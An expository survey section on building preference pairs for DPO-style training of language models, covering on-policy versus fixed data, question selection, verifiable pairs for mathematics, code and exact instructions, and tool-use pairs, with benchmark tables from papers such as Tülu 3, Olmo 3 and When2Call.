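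The developers of Tülu 3 tested preference pairs in which the SFT model wrote one answer and another model wrote the other. *Tülu 3* reports that including such pairs gave better average results than a dataset written entirely by other models. But only 19,444 pairs in the final mixture, about 7%, came from the source labelled as on-policy.

Coverage does not fully explain why refreshing helps. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) describes an experiment that used every pair from an online run, shuffled, as a fixed dataset. This dataset covered the same answers as the online run, but the results were little better than with an ordinary fixed dataset. Timing may also matter. In the three-answer example, a comparison between B and C is most useful while the model is drifting towards C. Before then, the model may not have the problem that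 the comparison corrects.

### Choosing which questions to refresh

Online DPO takes a lot of compute because the model generates several answers to every question and a reward model scores them. Most methods for reducing this compute generate all the pairs first and then discard the less useful ones, which saves compute only in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, instead propose DOTA, a method that chooses the questions before generating the answers.

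1. The model generates pairs for a small random sample of questions. DOTA uses them to adjust an embedding model, so that questions likely to produce similar pairs have similar embeddings.
2. DOTA groups all the questions into clusters.
3. It selects a cluster, and the model answers a few of its questions. The reward model then labels the better and worse answers.
4. DOTA measures how strongly the current model favours the worse answer, using a score called preference perplexity: log π(y⁻|x) − log π(y⁺|x).
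5. It keeps selecting clusters until it has enough pairs, then trains the model on them. The trained model becomes the new reference model, and the process starts again.

To select a cluster, DOTA uses a rule from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many coins on the others. Each cluster's score is

average preference perplexity + α √(2 log N / (n + 1)),

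where n is the number of times DOTA has selected that cluster, N is the total number of selections and α sets the importance of exploration. The second term is larger for clusters that DOTA has rarely tried, so it doesn't keep asking similar questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested DOTA with Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models on 13 tasks. It cut the total computation for generation and training to about a third, with results comparable to using every question. Compared with the best earlier selection methods, it halved the computation and improved accuracy by about 2%.

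The mathematical argument for preference perplexity is weaker than these results. Zhang and colleagues present it as an estimate of how much a pair will change the model that takes little compute. But at the start of each round, the DPO loss gives every pair the same weight, however unlikely the chosen answer is. The score also depends on length. If every token has an average log-probability of −0.5, a pair with a 200-token chosen answer and a 100-token rejected answer scores 50, while swapping the lengths gives −50. DOTA may therefore select more pairs with long chosen answers and add to length bias.

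Using a random third of the questions would also cut the cost about threefold, so DOTA is worthwhile only if it does better than a random sample of the same size. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested another selection method, which favours prompts on which the model is uncertain. In online DPO, this method had no consistent advantage over random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long. The model's own answers may already be such useful training data that careful selection adds little. The method did prevent some severe losses of general ability in Gemma 2B, the most fragile model tested. Unlike DOTA, it generated answers to all the candidate prompts before choosing among them, so the result does not rule out savings from choosing the questions first.

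Oh and colleagues also showed that training on newly generated answers can still make a model less accurate if the reward model used to score them is weak. Some models trained this way beat their starting versions in more than 90% of comparisons, but their accuracy on standard tests fell by over 10 points.

### When other models' answers are enough

Despite the theory, fixed pairs from other models often work well, as they did for Geng and colleagues and for Olmo 3. In early tests for Tülu 3, DPO on UltraFeedback's fixed pairs beat reinforcement learning. The best DPO run averaged 57.3, compared with 55.5 for the best PPO run and 55.7 for the SFT model. That DPO run used a version of the loss that corrects for length. The developers tried six settings of this version but only two of PPO, so more tuning of PPO might have narrowed the gap.

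One reason for this success is that developers usually make a single pass over the data with a low learning rate, which limits how far the model can drift. A model can also generalize from the answers compared in its training data to other answers. Song and colleagues showed this in a simulation with 100 possible answers, each described by 16 numerical features. Only the first 50 were compared in the data, but DPO still made the best answer more likely, even though it was not one of those 50. In a second simulation, the answers had no features in common, so the model could not learn anything about the unseen answers from the comparisons. DPO made those answers more likely on average, whether they were good or bad.

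Language models are more like the first simulation than the second, because answers to different prompts share facts, formats and ways of reasoning. This overlap can also cause problems, as when Geng and colleagues' model learned to overuse bold sections.

Fixed data may be better than the model's own answers when the starting model is weak. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models on UltraFeedback prompts, using either the dataset's original answers or answers from the model being trained. The same reward model labelled both kinds of pair. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores after one or two rounds of training.

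| Training data | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT) | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| UltraFeedback answers | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own answers | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| UltraFeedback answers twice | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| UltraFeedback answers, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own answers twice | 44.5 | About 19 | 5.6 |

Llama 3, already extensively trained, learned more from its own answers. Zephyr did best when it learned from other models' answers first and its own second. Phi-2 got slightly worse with its own answers in the first round. Sun, Li and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality answers close to its own. On-policy data cover the answers a model is likely to give, but they don't include good answers it would never write. Chat scores for three models are limited evidence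 for a general rule, although the pattern would explain why some developers start with fixed data.

Which kind of data works better also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compared the two kinds on different types of AlpacaEval prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on-policy data gave higher win rates in mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0), while other models' answers gave higher win rates in creative writing (by 2.9) and personal recommendations (by 3.3). These differences come from small groups of prompts within one test, but creative requests have many good answers, so drawing on a wider range of models plausibly helps.

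Li and Khashabi got their best results by drawing equally from other models' answers and the model's own, while keeping the total number of pairs the same. With the Tülu 3 SFT model and UltraFeedback prompts, the mixture scored 20.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 18.1 for HyPO, 15.2 for the model's own answers and 14.2 for other models' answers. On eight other tests, the mixture led by only about one point.

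Developers who mix answers from the trained model with answers from other models should make sure that an answer's source doesn't reveal whether it was chosen or rejected. *AIR* (2025) reports that a half-and-half mixture performed much worse when all the chosen answers came from the trained model and all the rejected ones from other models, or the reverse. The same problem arises when the same two models write every pair.

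Refreshing can also fail when the model's own answers share a fault. After reinforcement learning, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model wrote answers averaging 253 tokens, down from 367 after SFT. If all the candidates are short, preferring the best one does little to teach the model to write fuller answers. DPO on the fixed pairs raised the average length to 501 tokens and the average test score to 56.1, slightly above the 55.5 from online DPO alone. *Apertus 1.5* therefore trained the 70-billion-parameter model on fixed pairs first and refreshed pairs second, but used only refreshed pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model.

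## Pairs for reasoning, code and exact instructions

For mathematics, code and exact instructions such as word limits, a program can often determine which of two answers is better. Developers can then label preference pairs with few errors and without a person or a judge model. They can also use the same programs to train these skills without pairs, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

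### Building pairs from a check

The table gives an example of a pair for each skill.

| Skill | Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Add up all values of x for which 3^(x² + 4x + 4) = 9^(x + 2) | Finds x = 0 and x = −2, and answers −2 | Divides both sides by x + 2, loses one solution and answers 0 | Compare the result with the known answer |
| Code | Write a function that returns the largest number in a list | Passes every test | Starts its search at 0, so it returns 0 for a list of negative numbers | Run the tests |
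| Exact instruction | Summarize an article in at most 50 words | Has 46 words | Has 63 words | Count the words |

*MDPO* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, describes a common way to build pairs. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program compares their final answers with the known one. A correct solution becomes the chosen answer and an incorrect one the rejected answer. Problems that the model always or never solves produce no pairs. If the model solves a problem half the time, eight attempts will almost always include both correct and incorrect solutions. If it solves the problem 5% or 95% of the time, eight attempts will include both only about a third of the time. The pairs therefore cover mostly problems of medium difficulty for that model.

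*InfiAlign* (2025) pairs correct solutions from stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, with the SFT model's wrong answers. This produces pairs even for problems that the SFT model never solves. However, the two answers in each pair probably differ in style as well as correctness.

For code, developers can also make the rejected answer by inserting bugs into a working program, as in Code-Preference-Pairs. Djuhera and colleagues found that training on this dataset raised a Llama model's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, from 57.9 to 70.7, and a Qwen model's from 72.7 to 84.5. The Tülu 3 mixture, which is about five times as large, raised them only to 67.2 and 80.5. But training on Code-Preference-Pairs also lowered the Llama model's score on a set of school science questions from 55.0 to 45.1, while Qwen's barely changed.

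Preference pairs about a subject don't always improve a model's skill in it. The Tülu 3 team built preference sets for mathematics and code from synthetic prompts, but neither raised the scores it targeted, so the team left both out. In tests for Olmo 3, adding coding prompts lowered coding scores.

### Early methods for reasoning

*A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes how Pang and colleagues adapted DPO to reasoning in 2024. They trained a model on pairs of its own solutions over several rounds and added a term based on −log π(y⁺|x) to the DPO loss, where y⁺ is the correct solution to problem x. The term grows as the probability of the correct solution falls, a drop that DPO alone does not prevent.

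Mathematics may be especially prone to this problem. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that, under the Bradley–Terry model, a correct answer always beats a wrong one only if its score is infinitely higher. The DPO loss therefore keeps pushing the wrong solution's probability towards zero, whatever the value of β. Since the wrong solution shares many tokens with the correct one, this can also make good reasoning less likely.

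The second method, Step-DPO, compares single steps instead of whole solutions. In the example in the table, both solutions correctly reach (x + 2)² = 2(x + 2). A step-level pair would include everything up to that line in the prompt, so the correct steps would not be part of the rejected answer. The rejected step divides by x + 2, and the chosen step moves all the terms to one side. However, somebody has to find the first mistake, which is harder than checking the final answer.

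Developers have also used pairs to shorten reasoning. *ChainPrune* (2026) gives an example with the same equation, in which both solutions use the same algebra. The paper reports that training models with DPO to prefer shorter solutions made them worse at reasoning. It attributes this to the probabilities of the two solutions in a pair rising or falling together.

### How much correctness matters

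Lee and colleagues tested whether models learn from these pairs mainly because one solution is correct. They collected correct and incorrect solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems from Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model (one that writes out its reasoning before answering). They trained Nemotron-8B on all four combinations: correct preferred over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct.

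All four kinds of training improved the model's average in mathematics, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0. Training it to prefer correct solutions over incorrect ones worked best, but even the reversed pairs helped. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning. However, the incorrect solutions probably had worse reasoning on average, so this doesn't easily explain why preferring them helped. Some of the gain may come from an effect common to all four kinds of training.

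Another experiment gave better evidence that reasoning quality matters. A judge model rated 16,500 pairs of solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter one on five qualities, including factual accuracy and whether each step followed from the last. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in a given quality worked about as well as training on all of them. Selecting pairs by the gap in how well the steps followed from each other gave the most consistent results.

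Lee and colleagues also found that developers may not need to check the answers. They trained Nemotron-8B on pairs in which a 7-billion-parameter model's solution was always ranked above a 3-billion-parameter model's, and it improved about as much as it did with checked pairs from DeepSeek-R1.

### Dolci Think DPO

The Olmo 3 team also picked chosen answers by model size instead of checking them when it built Dolci Think DPO, the preference dataset for the reasoning model Olmo 3 Think. For each of the 200,000 prompts, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one, both with their reasoning. The team used this method because it follows the delta learning hypothesis and because too few open models showed their reasoning to form a varied pool of generators.

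Although the dataset is for a reasoning model, only 21% of its prompts come from mathematics and coding sources. Exact-instruction sources and science sources each supply another 11%, and WildChat and UltraFeedback together supply 37%. The team had tested different mixtures with ordinary answers, which took much less compute to generate, and reused the best mixtures.

The table shows results from *Olmo 3* for a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model. AIME 2025 is a high-school mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

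| Model | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (wrote the chosen answers) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (wrote the rejected answers) | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| After further SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

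Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered the Olmo model's average by 5.8 points, even though Qwen3 32B scored higher than the Olmo model on all ten tests. The Olmo 3 team suspects that these answers were still worse than those in the original SFT data. DPO that paired the same answers with much worse ones raised the average by 2.6 points and the AIME 2025 score by 7.5.

DPO also increased the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts. This suggests that the model learned to solve some new problems and did not just become more reliable on those it could already solve.

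The fall of 4.5 points on IFEval is too large to be chance, since repeated runs typically differ by about 0.9 points. The chosen answers themselves may be partly responsible, because SFT on them also lowered the score. The pairs may also teach exact instructions only weakly, because the larger model doesn't always follow instructions better. If the two Qwen models obeyed the training prompts as often as they pass IFEval, and independently of each other, only the chosen answer would obey in 33% of pairs, only the rejected answer in 8%, and both or neither in the other 59%. Such pairs would still favour obeying instructions, so their weakness doesn't explain why the score fell.

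### Preference pairs compared with RLVR

The Olmo 3 team also compared DPO with RLVR. The RLVR stage used programs to check responses on mathematics, code and exact instructions, and a judge model to score general chat. Each result comes from a single run, and the models trained with RLVR had 1,000 steps of it.

| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
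| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT and RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO alone improved the average by 2.6 points and RLVR alone by 1.8. Together they improved it by 4.0, nearly the sum of the two, so most of DPO's gain remained after RLVR. DPO helped more with code, but it hurt performance on exact instructions, and RLVR reversed that damage.

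The benefit of doing DPO first depended on the test. On AlpacaEval, which RLVR did not improve, the model that had DPO first stayed ahead throughout. On a mathematics test that RLVR targeted, the two models finished at about the same level. On AIME 2025, the model without DPO nearly caught up. Preference pairs are therefore most useful for abilities that the later reinforcement learning doesn't improve, but they can also give that training a better starting point.

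This advantage might shrink with more reinforcement learning. When the team extended RLVR for the 32-billion-parameter Think model from 750 to 2,300 steps, the model's AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 and was still improving when the run ended. The team did not run the comparison of starting points for that long.

RLVR made a bigger difference to the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, which is not a reasoning model. It scored 8.2 on AIME 2025 after SFT, 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after RLVR. For a skill like competition mathematics, a developer with enough computing power for long reinforcement learning would probably use preference pairs only as preparation. DPO is still attractive to developers with less computing power because it trains on stored answers.

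### Pairs for exact instructions

More than a third of the Tülu 3 preference mixture for the 8-billion-parameter model is meant to teach exact instructions. The team built these pairs in three ways:

- For 19,890 pairs, GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its constraints. The answer to the relaxed prompt became the rejected answer to the original. If the original asked for at most 50 words, for example, the relaxed version might allow 100.
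- For 65,530 pairs, the team added constraints of the kinds tested in IFEval to ordinary prompts. Several models answered, and GPT-4o picked the better answer as usual.
- For 10,792 pairs, GPT-4 searched WildChat for real requests that already contained constraints.

The first method significantly improved IFEval scores. To improve the second, the team generated another 66,000 pairs and kept only the roughly 26,000 whose chosen answer passed a program's check. In the other 40,000 or so, the answer GPT-4o preferred had broken a constraint. Adding the checked pairs raised the IFEval score by only about one point and slightly lowered the overall average, so the final mixture uses the unchecked pairs.

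The gain may have been small because the team checked only the chosen answers. If the rejected answer also obeyed the constraint, the model learned nothing about the constraint from that pair. Relaxing a constraint makes the two answers much more likely to differ in the intended way.

Olmo 3 has a similar gap between its prompts and its labels. The team combined prompts from Tülu 3 with additional constraints that a program could check. It used those checks to filter the SFT answers, but not to label the preference pairs.

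Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, wrote prompts with up to five constraints, collected answers from five models and checked the answers against the constraints. The chosen answer in each pair had to meet every constraint, and the rejected answer had to miss at least one. They compared DPO on these 31,751 pairs with reinforcement learning that used the same prompts, with the same checks as rewards. They measured the results on IFEval and on their own test, IFBench, which has 58 kinds of constraint that IFEval doesn't include.

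| Starting model | Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | Reinforcement learning | 89.7 | 30.6 |

Reinforcement learning scored higher in every comparison, by 9 to 10 points on IFEval but only 1 to 3 on IFBench. Much of its advantage was therefore on the familiar kinds of constraint that IFEval tests.

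The pairs may have done worse partly because they left out the hardest prompts, since a prompt with no correct answer can't produce a pair. The best of the five models met all the constraints in only 26% of its answers, and the models tended to succeed on the same easy prompts. Among the fully correct answers, 54% were for prompts with one constraint and only 2% for prompts with five. Reinforcement learning can keep sampling new answers to the hard prompts, and the rewards that Pyatkin and colleagues used could also give credit to answers that met only some of the constraints.

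*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) tries to get more usable pairs from prompts with several constraints. For example, a prompt may have six constraints, A to F, with one answer meeting A, B, C and D and another meeting D, E and F. Marking the first as chosen would also teach the model that E and F are undesirable. The method therefore reverses the constraints that the chosen answer missed, so if E was "use at most 50 words", it becomes "use more than 50 words". The chosen answer now meets all six constraints and the rejected one meets only D. No model has to write a perfect answer to the original prompt, but some reversed instructions may be ones that few users would give.

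*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) extends checking to constraints that nobody has written a program to check. A language model writes a checking function for each constraint, and the function must get at least five of six test cases right. An answer counts as good only if it passes every function. The five-of-six threshold may be too loose for long lists of constraints. If each function were right five times in six, and their errors were independent, five functions would all be right only about 40% of the time.

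Other researchers do not use preference pairs. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) trains models by reinforcement learning on prompts with up to six constraints that a program can check.

Rewarding a model only for meeting a prompt's constraints can make the rest of its answer worse. In a longer reinforcement learning run, Pyatkin and colleagues raised the Tülu 3 DPO model's IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When one model was asked how a flower shop should set its prices and given a list of words to include, it just repeated those words in bold. Adding a reward model trained on preference pairs kept the AlpacaEval score at 31.6, but the IFEval score rose only to 86.1.

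### A small set for repairing format

A few thousand pairs can be enough to reduce a specific fault. *Holistic Capability Preservation* (Tang, Fu and colleagues, April 2025) describes the training of Ring-Lite-Distill, a compact reasoning model from the Chinese company Ant Group that uses 2.75 billion of its 16.8 billion parameters at a time. After SFT, the model sometimes left out the markers that separate its reasoning from its answer, and it often repeated itself.

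The team first built 20,000 pairs to improve the model's answers and reduce repetition. The chosen answers repeated fewer phrases, and the team used simple rules, such as favouring longer answers, to select the rejected ones from the SFT model's output. It then added 3,000 human-curated pairs to fix the markers. These pairs kept the reasoning consistent but varied whether the format was correct.

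Keeping the reasoning the same in both answers matters because a marker may be only a few tokens in an answer of several thousand. If the reasoning also differed, its tokens would dominate the DPO loss, and the model would learn little about the markers.

After DPO on all 23,000 pairs, marker errors in a set of test answers fell from 94 to 49. Missing markers, the main fault, fell by about half, from 90 to 44, while redundant ones rose from 4 to 5. Tang and colleagues did not publish the model's reasoning scores after DPO, so it is unclear whether the training affected its other abilities.

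## Pairs for tool use

To use a tool, a language model writes a call, which is structured text that gives the tool's name and its arguments (the values the tool needs). Software runs the call and returns the result. The model then makes another call or answers the user. The prompt lists the available tools, and the list can change between conversations.

A program can check many tool calls by comparing each with a known correct call, much as it checks answers in mathematics. But a model also has to decide when to make a call and what to do with the result. The table gives an invented pair for each decision, using an airline's assistant with two tools. One searches for flights by origin, destination and date, and the other looks up a flight's status by its number.

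| Decision | Request | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to call | What is a codeshare flight? | Explains the term | Searches for flights |
| Which tool | Is flight 482 on time? | Looks up the flight's status | Searches for flights |
| Which arguments | Find flights from Oslo to Rome on 3 May | Searches for 3 May | Searches for 5 March |
| Whether to ask | Find me a flight to Rome on 3 May | Asks where the user is leaving from | Searches for flights from London |
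| Whether any tool fits | Refund my ticket | Explains that it cannot issue refunds | Calls a refund tool that does not exist |
| How to use the result | Is flight 482 on time? (The tool returns "delayed 40 minutes") | Reports the delay | Tells the user that the flight is on time |

Ordinary chat pairs teach little about tool use, because their prompts usually list no tools. The two responses in a pair can also differ only in a small detail. If one searches for the right date and the other for the wrong one, a judge that favours fluent or detailed answers has little basis for choosing between them. The companies with the most widely used agents keep their training pairs private, and the published examples come mainly from universities and from NVIDIA, IBM and Alibaba.

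### Teaching a model when not to call

Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, built pairs for cases where information or a suitable tool is missing. They started from questions that came with a correct call and had a language model, Mixtral 8x22B, rewrite them. Mixtral either left out one required argument, so that the question needed a follow-up, or wrote a related question that the tool could not answer, such as a request for grades when the only tool reads student records.

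Mixtral then wrote four responses to each question: a direct answer, a tool call, a follow-up question and an admission that the model cannot answer. The correct one became the chosen response, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected one. A tool call is correct for 4,500 of the 10,500 questions in the preference set, a follow-up question for 3,000 and an admission for 3,000. To keep the model from becoming too cautious, Ross and colleagues mixed in an equal share of pairs in which the chosen response is a correct call and the rejected one is a copy with a missing argument, a wrong value or a missing call.

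When2Call compared SFT on the new data with reward-aware preference optimization, a relative of DPO. The table shows the results on the When2Call test and on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests how well models choose tools and fill in their arguments. When2Call scores are F1 scores, which penalize both choosing a behaviour wrongly and failing to choose it when it is right. The last column shows how often the model chose a tool call when the prompt listed no tools.

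| Model | Training | When2Call | BFCL, call needed | BFCL, no tool fits | Invented tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Ordinary tool-use SFT | 29.7 | 57.9 | 41.1 | 16% |
| 4B | SFT including When2Call | 48.1 | 51.7 | 67.5 | 4.3% |
| 4B | Ordinary SFT, then When2Call pairs | 51.0 | 54.0 | 77.4 | 1.9% |
| 8B | Ordinary tool-use SFT | 31.9 | 62.2 | 36.3 | 19% |
| 8B | SFT including When2Call | 49.4 | 57.5 | 61.0 | 7.0% |
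| 8B | Ordinary SFT, then When2Call pairs | 52.4 | 62.5 | 78.1 | 1.2% |

Both methods taught the models to hold back from calling tools. SFT also made them worse at calling a tool when they should, by 6.2 and 4.7 points, while preference training made the smaller model 3.9 points worse and the larger one no worse. This advantage may come from the rejected answers or from the damaged calls, which only the preference data included. Every question in the dataset needs a tool, so no pair teaches the model to answer directly, as it should when a user asks what a codeshare flight is.

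Other projects balance caution against usefulness in similar ways. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) describes pairs in which one response admits that the model lacks a tool and the other invents the tool and its output. It also includes pairs in which the tool is available and the chosen response calls it. *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (2024) ranks a correct call highest, giving up or asking for help next, and a hallucinated call lowest.

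*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA built three groups of pairs, about 50,000 in total, from only 2,000 mathematics and science problems. In one group, the prompt listed no tools, and the rejected response tried to call one anyway. In the other two, one with tools listed and one without, only the correctness of the answer determined which response was preferred. DPO on these pairs reduced invented tool calls and made the model's reasoning more accurate.

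### Comparing single calls

Most errors in a single call are in the details. *ToolRM* reports the types of error in 1,500 pairs that IBM collected to test reward models. Of the incorrect calls, 43% had a wrong argument value, 27% named the wrong function and 16% involved the wrong number of calls. In one pair, the only error is a player count of 5 instead of 6.

Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, used a rule to turn such details into preferences. Five models answered prompts from seven tool-use datasets, and a program compared their calls with a reference response. A response with the wrong number of calls scores 0. Otherwise, its score is

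(1/n) Σ (1 if the tool's name matches, otherwise 0) × (share of arguments that match),

summed over the n calls in the reference. A flight search with the right origin and destination but the wrong date scores 2/3. If another response gets only the destination right, it scores 1/3, and the first becomes the chosen one although it is also wrong. The final dataset has 30,000 pairs, balanced between small and large score differences.

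If the reference contains no call, the rule gives every response without one a score of 1. A response that asks where the user is leaving from therefore ties with one that makes up a fare, and no pair compares them. *When2Call* was designed to cover such cases.

Developers can also use such rules as rewards in reinforcement learning, without building pairs. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) gives up to 0.2 points for a readable format, 0.3 for correct names and 0.5 for correct arguments, and subtracts 0.1 for each extra call. This reward has the same weakness, since any response without a call earns the full score when no call is appropriate.

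Li, Tu and colleagues used their pairs to train reward models that explain their judgement before choosing a response. They tested these reward models on 2,983 harder pairs containing errors made by seven strong models. The table compares one of the reward models with the model it was trained from, a general judge model, and a general reward model.

| Model | All pairs | Conversations with several requests |
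|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet as judge | 64.2 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 57.6 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking, trained on tool-use pairs | 71.9 | 52.1 |
| InternLM2 7B Reward | 71.2 | 61.2 |

Training on tool-use pairs helped a great deal, but the comparison between the trained judge and InternLM2 is uneven because their chance levels differ. The judge had to pick the better response twice, with the order swapped, so it would score 25% by guessing. InternLM2, a reward model that scores each response separately, would score 50% by guessing. On the longer conversations, the trained judge scored 27 points above chance and InternLM2 scored 11 points above.

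IBM trained reward models on 180,000 pairs of correct and incorrect tool calls. Using the largest reward model to pick the best of 32 attempts raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's average score across five tests from 39.5 to 64.4, about what a 32-billion-parameter model scored with a single attempt. But on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the same method lowered the score of xLAM-2 8B, a strong tool-use model, from 67.0 to 61.6. Nearly half of the training pairs came from multi-turn conversations, so a lack of such data doesn't easily explain the drop.

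### Finding the step that went wrong

An agent, a model that works through a task by making many tool calls, may take dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. If each step is right 95% of the time and any error ruins the task, a ten-step run succeeds about 60% of the time, and about seven in eight steps in the failed runs are still correct. When a developer pairs a successful run with a failed one, DPO lowers the probability of those correct steps along with the wrong ones. Correct steps shared by both runs cancel out, but two runs usually diverge early.

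| What the pair compares | How to build it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single calls | Check each call against a known correct one | Cheap, with exact checks | Counts valid alternatives as errors |
| Single steps | Try different actions from the same point in a run | Locates the mistake | Often needs many repeated runs |
| Groups of steps | Compare two attempts at the same subtask | Covers actions that only work together | Depends on where the subtask starts and ends |
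| Whole runs | Compare a success with a failure | Reflects the final result | Penalizes correct steps in failed runs |

*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the case for comparing groups of actions with the task of getting an apple from a fridge. Walking to the fridge, opening it and taking the apple are useful only together. Judging each action separately is also noisy. If an action leads to success 60% of the time, an estimate from five runs will typically be off by about 20 percentage points. Gao and colleagues used a language model to divide expert runs into subtasks, and combined pairs over groups, single steps and whole runs. They report that this beat earlier methods on three tests of long tasks.

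Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, compared single decisions in simulated environments that software can reset:

1. The SFT model attempts a task, and the software saves the state of the environment before up to ten of its decisions.
2. At each saved point, the model writes two alternatives to its original decision.
3. The software restores the saved state for each alternative, and the model continues to the end of the task.
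4. A program checks the results. If one decision led to success and another to failure, they form a pair.

The later steps determine the label, but the DPO loss includes only the decision itself. Chosen and rejected decisions average 68 and 70 tokens, so the pairs have little length bias. The labels can be wrong, because a good decision counts as a failure if the model makes an unrelated mistake later.

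This produced only 1,150 pairs. The table shows a 30-billion-parameter model's scores before and after training on them. MCP-Atlas tests the use of many different tools, and τ²-bench simulates customer service. The last column gives the change in score as a number of tasks.

| Test | Before SFT | After SFT | After DPO | Change from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | 68.7 | 73.7 | 79.8 | +7 tasks |
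| τ²-bench, telecoms | 36.0 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 0 |
| BFCL multi-turn, missing argument | 25.5 | 47.0 | 55.0 | +16 |
| BFCL multi-turn, missing function | 17.0 | 63.0 | 61.5 | −3 |
| BFCL multi-turn, other tasks | 39.5 | 66.3 | 67.3 | +4 |
| MCP-Atlas | 16.9 | 52.8 | 56.2 | +3 |

SFT on about 30,000 successful runs accounts for most of the improvement. The pairs help most clearly on tasks with a missing argument, where the model has to notice that it lacks information. Several of the other changes involve only a handful of tasks and might not recur in a second run. Yuan and colleagues did not report results for further SFT on the chosen decisions alone, so the gains from the pairs may not depend on the rejected decisions.

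Correct runs are hard to obtain for agents that work with images, so *Iterative Tool Usage Exploration for Multimodal Agents via Step-wise Preference Tuning* (2025) uses AI feedback to compare steps. *MATRIX* (2025) uses 11,000 step-level pairs after SFT on 177,000 runs.

Reward models that score single steps also need training on tool use. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests such models on 984 pairs of actions. For some pairs, a language model found the first wrong step in a failed run and wrote a correction. Three other models checked the labels, and people agreed with 96% of a sample of 100. Many open models and reward models built for mathematics or web browsing scored below 55%, barely better than guessing. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on tool-use pairs scored highest among the non-proprietary models.

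Some steps aren't clearly right or wrong. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) uses three labels, including a neutral one for reasonable exploration and for calls that fail for outside reasons. Forcing such steps into pairs could teach an agent not to explore. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) covers whole runs, testing whether reward models recognize good planning, recovery from errors, safe refusals and cases where the tools are irrelevant.

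### Olmo 3 without tool-use pairs

The Olmo 3 team taught tool use through SFT but took no preference pairs from its tool-use data. *Olmo 3* reports scores on three tool-use benchmarks after each stage of training the Instruct models. BFCL tests the tool calls themselves. SimpleQA contains factual questions that the model can answer by searching the web, and LitQA2 contains questions about scientific papers that it can look up.

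| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, BFCL | 48.9 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 74.2 | 79.8 | 79.3 |
| 7B, LitQA2 | 38.0 | 43.3 | 38.2 |
| 32B, BFCL | 57.0 | 58.6 | 58.8 |
| 32B, SimpleQA | 82.3 | 85.3 | 84.7 |
| 32B, LitQA2 | 47.6 | 53.3 | 55.6 |

Preference training on other subjects did not damage the models' ability to call tools, and they became better at answering questions with search. The LitQA2 gains are weak evidence because the test has only 75 questions, so a gain of 5.3 points is just four more correct answers. The SimpleQA gain is more convincing because it appears at both model sizes and the 7B model's scores are averages of three runs.

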